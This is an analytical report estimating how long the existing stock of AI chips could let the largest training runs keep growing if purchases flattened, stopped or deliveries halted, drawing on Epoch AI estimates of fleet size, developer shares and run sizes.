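# How long existing AI chips could support larger training runs if new spending stopped

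## The question and the formula behind it

Developers train large AI models on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors designed to do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The amount of arithmetic in the largest training runs for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Developers achieved this by using more chips, switching to faster ones and training for longer. Because chips are expensive, one might expect runs to stop growing soon after companies stopped buying them.

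Yet the largest run uses only a very small share of existing chips. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One million would let a developer carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. A developer that received no new chips could therefore still train something bigger. It could move chips from its other work, rent them from companies using them for other purposes, or run the training for more months. All of these options have limits, and old chips fail in the meantime. The main difficulty in calculating how long growth could continue is finding those limits, since the arithmetic is easy once they are known.

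This question is only about the size of training runs. Better algorithms and data can also improve models when run size stays fixed, so progress would not end just because runs stopped growing.

### Units and terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on the kind of numbers AI models use. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so its list may well be missing larger, more recent runs.

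AI chips differ widely in speed, so their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100e. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion such operations a second, the figure used for the estimates in *Largest AI Data Center*. These peaks are specifications on paper, and two chips with the same peak can perform differently. Nvidia's H800 matches the H100's peak but moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that it reaches a smaller fraction of its peak in use.

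The installed stock, or fleet, is all the AI chips running in data centres at a given date. It is smaller than the number of chips ever sold, because new chips are installed weeks or months after they are sold and some old ones are no longer in use.

AI developers use their chips for research and inference. Research compute covers the final training run, which produces a released model, and the earlier work of running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Inference means running a trained model, usually to answer users, though developers also do it to generate data for further training. Epoch AI interprets the reported figures to mean that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and half for serving users. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only about a tenth of the company's research spending in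 2024.

### Three kinds of spending freeze

Epoch AI's newsletters have come closest to asking how much larger training runs could get on existing chips. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho predicted that investment in computing would slow, but that developers might still enlarge training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger fraction of their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could also grow by taking over compute that others use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considered the effect on capability. It projected that, if OpenAI's compute grows as the company forecasts, AI agents would complete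 month-long software tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

The other discussions are forum debates about a crash in AI investment. Remmelt (2025), in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, expected a crash to weaken the leading developers. Vladimir Nesov replied that it would mostly hurt cloud providers, and that oversupply would make compute cheap. Remmelt agreed but disliked the implication that the remaining researchers would have cheap chips for at least three years. In another thread, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a commenter projected that training compute would reach 200 to 400 times that of current models by 2031, and thought a burst bubble might cut that figure by up to two-thirds. A contrary argument on Benjamin Todd's Substack is that growth in compute depends on growth in investment, so a burst could slow AI much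 more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "crash", which covers events with very different effects on the supply of chips.

Under flat spending, yearly chip purchases stay at their current dollar amount. This would be a shock to an industry used to rapid growth, but the fleet would keep growing because last year's chips stay in place and the same money buys more capacity each year. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023.

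In an order stop, companies place no new orders but take delivery of the chips they have already ordered and finish the sites under construction. How much still arrives depends on lead times, which Edelman and Ho estimate at around half a year for a large purchase of chips and one to two years for a data centre that costs a few billion dollars. They treat long lead times as a limit on growth, but after an order stop, longer lead times would reduce the immediate effect because more capacity would still be on its way.

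A delivery stop, in which no further chips enter the fleet, is the harshest case and the easiest to calculate. A financial crash alone is unlikely to cause one. A war or blockade might, because TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains.

### What determines the size of a run

Six factors multiply to give the number of FLOP in a training run:

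run size = fleet × developer's share of the fleet × run's share of the developer's chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

The product of the first three is the number of chips on the run. Multiplying that number by peak speed, utilisation and duration is the standard way to estimate a run's training compute from its hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes it as one of two main methods for the institute's database of models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula to companies that must calculate their own training compute. Splitting the number of chips into a fleet and two shares is useful here because a spending freeze affects the fleet, while developers can still change the shares.

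In a hypothetical example with round numbers, the fleet is 20 million H100e and one developer uses a tenth of it, or 2 million. A developer can increase its share without any new chips being made by renting existing ones, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e. In the example, the developer gives 5% of its chips, or 100,000, to the training run and uses the other 1.9 million to serve users and carry out experiments. Each H100e has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so the 100,000 could in theory do 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second together.

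The chips will not reach their peak speed, because they lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs. At 30%, the chips in the example perform 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, a run using this half a percent of the fleet performs about 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4.

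The H100e is defined by an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Many training runs use 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is half as high, so the same chips at the same utilisation would complete half as many operations. For a given number format, the peak speed of an H100e is fixed by definition, so a better chip adds more H100e to the fleet.

If chip deliveries stop, a run can grow only through the developer's share, the run's share, utilisation and duration. Utilisation has mattered little so far, and Epoch AI left it out of its breakdown of past growth because the trend was too small. Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48% of the growth to the number of chips, depending on how many of the top models it includes, and about a third to longer training. That leaves perhaps a quarter for faster chips, a source of growth that would end if deliveries stopped.

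Developers have mostly been able to expand training runs without using a larger share of the available chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power behind frontier runs was growing about 2.4 times a year while the world's stock of Nvidia chips grew 2.3 times, so runs were using a nearly constant fraction of the stock. They could grow faster than the stock only by using a larger fraction of it, and "this cannot go on indefinitely".

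Headroom, written H, measures how far it could go on: it is the number of times larger than today's largest run a run could be on the existing fleet. It equals the product of the possible changes in the four factors. Suppose the developer in the example doubled its share of the fleet (× 2), gave the run half of its chips instead of 5% (× 10) and trained for 200 days (× 2), but lost some utilisation, from 30% to 24%, by spreading the work over more sites (× 0.8). Its headroom would be 32. (Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter uses "headroom" more narrowly, for the part of the world's chips that the leading developers have yet to take.)

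### How long the headroom lasts

The cushion is the time for which runs could keep growing at a given rate before the headroom is gone. The formula for it below is original arithmetic, not a published result. Let runs grow by a factor G each year, and let the fleet lose a fraction d of its capacity each year to failure and retirement, which is the rate of attrition. After t years the developer wants a run Gᵗ times as large as today's. The largest run that the shrunken fleet allows is H × (1 − d)ᵗ times as large as today's. Growth ends when the two meet:

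Gᵗ = H × (1 − d)ᵗ

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

t = ln H / (ln G − ln(1 − d))

With a headroom of 32, fivefold growth and no attrition, the cushion is 2.2 years. If a tenth of the fleet is lost each year, the cushion falls to 2.0 years. The table gives the cushion for other values of headroom and attrition, with growth still fivefold.

| Headroom | No attrition | 10% a year | 30% a year |
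|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The cushion rises only with the logarithm of headroom, so a headroom of 100 gives just twice the cushion of a headroom of 10. Each doubling of headroom adds five months, whatever the starting point. Even a huge fleet therefore doesn't provide a long cushion, but errors in the headroom figure also have a limited effect, since being wrong by a factor of two changes the estimate by only five months. The growth rate matters somewhat more. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year. Without attrition, a headroom of 100 would last 3.3 years at fourfold growth and 2.6 years at sixfold.

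Modest attrition hardly shortens the cushion, because G is so large. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and losing a tenth of the fleet each year adds only 0.11 to it, which shortens the cushion by about two months at a headroom of 100. Attrition would matter more if developers accepted slower growth. If runs grew by half each year, the same headroom would last 11.4 years without attrition and 9.0 with it. Attrition also matters more once the headroom is gone, because the largest possible run then shrinks with the fleet.

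The other two freezes need small changes to the formula. In an order stop, the chips still in the pipeline raise the headroom once. If they increased the fleet by half and arrived before the headroom ran out, the cushion would grow by about three months. Under flat spending, the fleet keeps growing, so its yearly growth factor replaces 1 − d. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, the fleet would eventually grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and at that rate a headroom of 100 would last 3.8 years instead of 2.9.

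The same arithmetic fits the published estimates fairly well. In an example in its 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI supposes that two developers hold 20% of the world's chips and that their stock grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five; the formula, with G at 1.33, gives 2.4 and 4.8 years. Edelman and Ho expected one to two more years of fivefold annual growth, which would require headroom of 5 to 25 if no new chips arrived. They assumed that developers' stocks would keep growing, but more slowly, so their estimate requires less reallocation than that.

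## How large the fleet is and what would still arrive

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

No public register lists the world's AI chips, and most chipmakers do not disclose how many they sell. Epoch AI therefore works out sales from company revenue, estimated prices and occasional disclosures. Its estimates cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon.

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's sales records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers estimate the number sold. They take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing hardware and subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services. They split the rest among chip models, guided by what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and divide each model's share by its average price. For the H100 and the similar H200, they use a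 range of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, because reports of prices disagree and some buyers get their chips as part of complete servers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so if Huang's round numbers are right, the model was short by a little under a million H100e, at a time when the world total was about 16 million.

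Google's TPUs are harder to count, because Google buys them from the chip company Broadcom and publishes no numbers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue of about $20 billion in 2025. About 65% of it came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for some $12 billion. To convert that spending into a number of chips, the paper estimates each chip's price from its manufacturing cost and an assumed Broadcom profit margin of around 60%, which gives about $12,000 for a TPUv7. One research firm puts that price at $8,000, in which case the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

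Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. It knew of about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses built for Anthropic, judged that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips, and estimated a total of 2.5 million. For Huawei, it relied on outside analysts, who disagree widely. It counts about 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely in China.

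Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction. A 1.5-fold error in the size of the fleet would change the cushion by only about three months at fivefold annual growth.

The count begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the others, and it leaves out gaming GPUs and the custom chips that Meta buys from Broadcom. These gaps make the total too low. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, which makes the total too high. Both errors should be small, because sales have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of the total.

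### The total, sold and running

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100e. These chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, about twice New York City's average consumption. By May, Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e through the end of 2025.

Fewer than 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, because installation takes time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to first revenue. It had cut this to weeks later that year. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company has the chips, for instance when Nvidia sells to a firm that builds servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months between Nvidia's sales and when OpenAI can use the chips. A lag of one quarter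 would mean about 16 million H100e were running then, and a lag of two quarters would mean about 12 million.

The total has risen quickly since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and notes that it may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. Meanwhile, Google's supply was growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's.

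The following projection for late 2026 is this report's own calculation from these figures, not an Epoch AI estimate. The shares and shipments in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply sales of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, each quarter's sales are 1.26 times the previous quarter's, so sales in the four quarters of 2026 would be about 5.7, 7.1, 8.9 and 11.2 million H100e.

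| Million H100e | Sold | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| End of September 2026 (projected) | 42 | 33 | 26 |
| End of 2026 (projected) | 53 | 42 | 33 |

Another Epoch AI finding supports the middle row. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 would have grown to 42 million a year later.

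A cruder check gives a higher number. Using Epoch AI's records, Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large sites represented about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. That implies a total of about 44 million H100e, compared with 33 million sold by mid-year in the projection. Some of the sites were still under construction, which may explain part of the difference. The projection is the safer figure, though it could easily be several million too low.

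A single developer could not use all of this capacity, because it is spread across countries with different export rules. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares held at the end of 2026, about 38 million of the 53 million H100e sold would be in the United States.

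### How old the chips are

Rapid growth makes the fleet young. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 every year, then a year ago the total was 1/2.5, or 40%, of what it is now. The other 60% is less than a year old. Going back another year, the total was 40% of 40%, or 16%, so 24% of today's fleet is between one and two years old. In general, the share of the fleet bought within the past *a* years is

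1 − 2.5⁻ᵃ

Half of the capacity is therefore less than nine months old.

The real age profile is close to this one, although sales have not followed a smooth curve. Epoch AI's quarterly records add up to about 0.3 million H100e for 2022 and 1.3 million for 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. Subtracting the sales for 2022, 2023 and 2025 from the total gives the figure for 2024. The last column adds projected sales for 2026.

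| Age of capacity | Steady growth of 2.5× | Sold by end of 2025 | Sold by end of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| 1–2 years | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 2–3 years | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Over 3 years | 6% | 1% | 3% |

Assuming steady growth overstates the share of the oldest chips, because sales were much smaller in the years before the 2023 surge. The breakdown by chip model also suggests that the fleet is young. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 1.9 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, together about 40% of the world's supply. Both are Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began shipping only in late 2024.

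If deliveries stopped, retiring old chips would remove little capacity at first. Scrapping every chip sold before 2024 would remove about 3% of the fleet projected for the end of 2026. Retirements would remove more capacity later, because no new chips would arrive to offset the fleet's aging. After two years, every chip would be at least two years old, and about 60% of the fleet would be between two and three years old.

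### What an order stop would leave in the pipeline

If companies stopped ordering chips at the end of 2026, capacity would keep growing for some months as they switched on chips that had already been sold and chips that were still on order.

The uninstalled chips are easier to estimate. If chips are installed one quarter after they are sold, the uninstalled chips are all of the last quarter's sales, or about 11 million H100e in the projection. If the lag is two quarters, there are about 20 million. Installing them would make the running fleet 1.3 to 1.6 times as large, which would support two to four months of fivefold growth according to the cushion formula.

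Some chips sit unused because there aren't enough warm shells, which are buildings that already have power and cooling. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "I don't have warm shells to plug into," as quoted by the investor Tunguz. If chip orders stopped, construction would have time to catch up, and such chips would come into use.

Chips on order are harder to count. Edelman and Ho put the lead time for a large purchase at about half a year, which suggests that roughly two quarters of deliveries would follow the last order. At the rate projected for the end of 2026, these deliveries would add about 22 million H100e. If existing orders were large enough to keep deliveries growing at their previous pace, they would add about 32 million. The fleet would then level off at 75 to 85 million H100e, or 1.8 to 2.6 times the capacity running when orders stopped. Training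 runs growing fivefold a year could then keep growing for another four to seven months. Buyers who ran out of money might try to cancel their orders, so the uninstalled chips are more likely to add capacity than the chips on order.

The large contracts and forecasts that AI developers announce are a poor guide to how many chips are on order, because they are for power and computing services. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, which will take several years to complete. OpenAI has forecast that its data-centre capacity will grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A cloud company that promises capacity for 2028 may not yet have ordered the chips for it, and would never do so if new orders stopped.

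The same problem affects sites under construction, which are the largest part of the pipeline by projected capacity. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on an International Energy Agency study that lists 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. OpenAI's 1.9 GW held about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. At that density, 50 GW would hold about 45 million H100e, and newer chips would fit more computing into the same power. But some of these sites are already running, and others will not open for years. Data centres take longer to build than chips take to arrive, so many companies start building before they have ordered all the chips. If orders stopped, sites due to open within about half a year could still fill up, but many of the later ones would stand partly empty.

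New buildings could still help a developer enlarge a training run. The developer could move existing chips into one, or bring together chips that had been spread over several sites. The total number of chips would stay the same.

### How much the fleet grows if spending stays flat

Flat spending would slow the fleet's growth without ending it. As Epoch AI puts it, "flat compute capex can still grow the compute stock for years". (Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings.)

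The fleet's age profile indicates how fast it would grow if spending stayed flat. If 60% of the fleet is less than a year old, last year's spending bought 0.6 of the present fleet. If computing power per dollar improves by 37% a year, the same spending would buy 0.6 × 1.37 = 0.82 times the present fleet in the first year, 0.6 × 1.37² = 1.13 times in the second, and 1.54 times in the third. Before retirements, the fleet would therefore grow to 1.8, 2.9 and 4.5 times its present size over the three years.

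The 37% falls between two Epoch AI figures for the yearly improvement in AI chips' cost-effectiveness: about 30% historically, according to its newsletter, and 49% since 2023. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) splits the expected growth of the fleet into a factor of 1.35 a year from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them. The 1.35 is close to the 37% rate, but it refers to performance per unit of chip area rather than per dollar.

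| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 37% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 49% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| No freeze: fleet grows 2.5× a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |

Assuming 30% or 49% improvement makes hardly any difference in the first year. Even with no improvement, the fleet would nearly triple in three years if spending stayed flat, because last year's purchases were so large compared with everything before them. But it would still be less than a third of the size it would have reached with continued growth.

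At 37%, the fleet grows by a factor of 1.8 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and the factor then falls gradually towards 1.37. With a headroom of 100, training runs could grow fivefold a year for about four years, compared with 2.9 years if deliveries stopped and no chips failed.

These figures hold annual spending at last year's total. Freezing it at the latest quarter's rate would be a milder limit, because purchases rise during the year. In the 2026 projection, sales in the last quarter are equivalent to 45 million H100e a year, compared with 33 million for the full year. At the last quarter's rate, the fleet would roughly double in the first year.

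Chip prices could also change once spending stopped rising. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, one of the Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to make, and it assumes that buyers pay $33,000 to $42,000 for the version in Nvidia's large server racks. Nvidia could halve that price and still charge nearly three times the cost of production. If weaker demand forced that cut, the same spending would buy twice as many chips, as long as factories could make them. But a long slump might leave chipmakers with less money to develop better designs. Demand showed no sign of weakness in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI noted that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

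### How near a freeze is

Spending was still rising steeply in 2026. Epoch AI expected capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, with the largest cloud companies increasing theirs by about 70% a year. According to Morales, forecasts as late as November still showed the power demand of AI data centres doubling by 2030, driven by $4 trillion in spending.

Paying for expansion is getting harder. In a June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Isabel Juniewicz found that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, the five companies as a group have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors to keep expanding. This makes flat spending more plausible than a complete stop in orders, since a company that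 can no longer borrow can still spend what it earns. Lenders did not yet seem to be holding the industry back. In August, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded from a study of how Anthropic's expansion was financed that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in frontier compute.

Electricity may set a limit sooner. Morales describes power grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck. If grid connections fell behind, the running fleet would grow more slowly even if companies kept buying chips at the old pace, and more hardware would sit in warehouses.

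Any freeze would probably begin with a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that the same five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one company responsible for a fifth of all purchases bought nothing for a year while the others kept to the trend, the fleet would still grow to 2.2 times its size, instead of 2.5.

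## How much of the fleet one training run uses now

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies other than the ones that train most of the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get theirs from parent companies that also need chips for advertising, search or cloud customers. To find how much of the fleet one run uses, it helps to start with the chips each developer can use, then narrow to those used for research, and then to those used for the final run.

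### What the five largest developers have

Epoch AI has estimated how many chips were available to five developers in December 2025. The last column shows each median estimate as a share of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the time.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of running fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
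| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running fleet. If only 12 million H100e were running, the five had about half.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for OpenAI on the company's statement that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It converts that capacity into chips using the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt powers about 690 H100e. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts for 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt powers about 1,210. OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, and that OpenAI kept its older chips because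 it rents on long contracts. That implies about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, with some older A100s, and an average of roughly 900 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.7 million H100e for 1.9 GW.

The main doubt is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW. Epoch AI thinks the figure most likely covers only computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other building needs. In that case, OpenAI could have had little more than a million H100e. A separate estimate, based on the company's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million H100e.

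The evidence for most of the others is weaker. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. About half of that was probably Amazon's Trainium2, which does less computing per watt than the other chips. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, although by the memo's figures, it had about three-quarters as much power. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e running and that Google DeepMind used a little under half of them, but says this involves significant guesswork. Perhaps half of Meta's chips are used for the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. SpaceXAI's fleet is easier to estimate because its parent company has disclosed how many chips are in its two large Colossus campuses near Memphis.

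These estimates leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, but OpenAI doesn't control them and could not move them to a training run.

Developers' fleets grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, about four times their computing capacity a year earlier. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, or 17% of the 42 million projected to be running. If its capacity only tripled, its share would be 12%. Anthropic may be catching up, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

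### How much goes to research, and how much to final runs

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of press reports. The reports gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research compute, with the cost of the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted that $1 billion as $2 billion, which brings the total to $5 billion.

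Research took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, as its user base grew. But OpenAI's total compute grew so fast that research compute still roughly tripled, from somewhat under 300,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 900,000 a year later.

Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures of $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. Research's share in 2026 is harder to estimate. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, but that figure combines the cost of serving customers with other uses.

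Most research compute goes to experiments and other work before the final run. Denain and Wu could compare OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The companies did not say how much of that spending went to final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the FLOP used in each released model's final run. They divided the FLOP by the speed each chip probably achieved to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They compared the total for a year's models with research spending in a period starting one quarter earlier, since developers pay for a model's training before they release it.

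| Company | Research share of compute spending | Final runs' share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 74% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (mostly 2025) | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | 95% | 12.3% |

MiniMax's high figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, and their median estimate is about 40% of the company's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the research spending still includes the experiments for those models.

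The study also compares spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Only one of the three companies was at the frontier, with data for a single year. The assumed speed of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is uncertain too. This stage uses chips inefficiently, and the article's main text assumes 5–20% utilisation, while the appendix gives 1–10%.

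Even so, the percentages allow a rough estimate. If OpenAI had 11% of the running fleet, used half of that share for research and used a tenth of the research compute for final runs, all its final runs together used about 0.5% of the fleet's capacity over a year, and the largest single run used less.

### The largest known runs

Estimating the share from a run's total compute gives a similar answer. In 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, one H100e completes about 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have needed 53,000 H100e for a full year. That is 0.3% of what a fleet of 16 million H100e could do in that time.

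Developers normally finish a training run in less than a year. To finish this one in a hundred days, a developer would need about 195,000 H100e at once, or 1.2% of the fleet. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve that number. xAI trained Grok 4 in or before the first half of 2025, when the running fleet was perhaps half as large as at the end of the year, so the run's share of the fleet was about twice as high.

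By the end of 2025, a single data centre could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five or six weeks. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total.

The best evidence for 2026 concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, Brockman calls it "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs." Huang says they were Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200, so 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100e.

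The length of the run is harder to determine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 March 2026 that the company was training what he expected to be the world's best model at its site in Abilene, Texas. The tracking page *GPT 6* says this was probably GPT-6, but Altman's remark doesn't show when training began or ended. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI released in early 2025, took 90 to 165 days to train. If GPT-6 Astra took as long on 250,000 H100e, the run used between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or up to 2.1 × 10²⁷ if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

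With either format, the run would have used 62,000 to 115,000 H100e-years. About 20 to 26 million H100e were probably running in the second quarter of 2026, so the run would have used 0.3–0.5% of the fleet's yearly output and about 1% of its chips at any one time. If the fleet reaches 42 million H100e by the end of the year, the same run would use 0.6% of the chips.

Another developer may have done a larger training run without announcing it, and OpenAI may have used many more than 100,000 chips. But the estimate would have to be far too low for one run to have used more than a few per cent of the fleet. Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI. If these are the same type, they would provide about a million H100e, or 2.4% of the fleet projected for the end of 2026.

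### How the share has changed

For years, the largest training runs grew faster than the fleet, partly because they lasted longer, while using a nearly constant share of its chips at any one time. OpenAI's runs have since become much smaller relative to its fleet. The table compares OpenAI's largest known run of 2024 with GPT-6 Astra. The totals for chips in use at the time are interpolated between Epoch AI's year-end estimates or, for 2026, projected from them.

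| | GPT-4.5 (2024) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| H100e used for the run | 40,000–100,000 | about 250,000 |
| OpenAI's H100e at the time | about 200,000 | 2.3–3.5 million |
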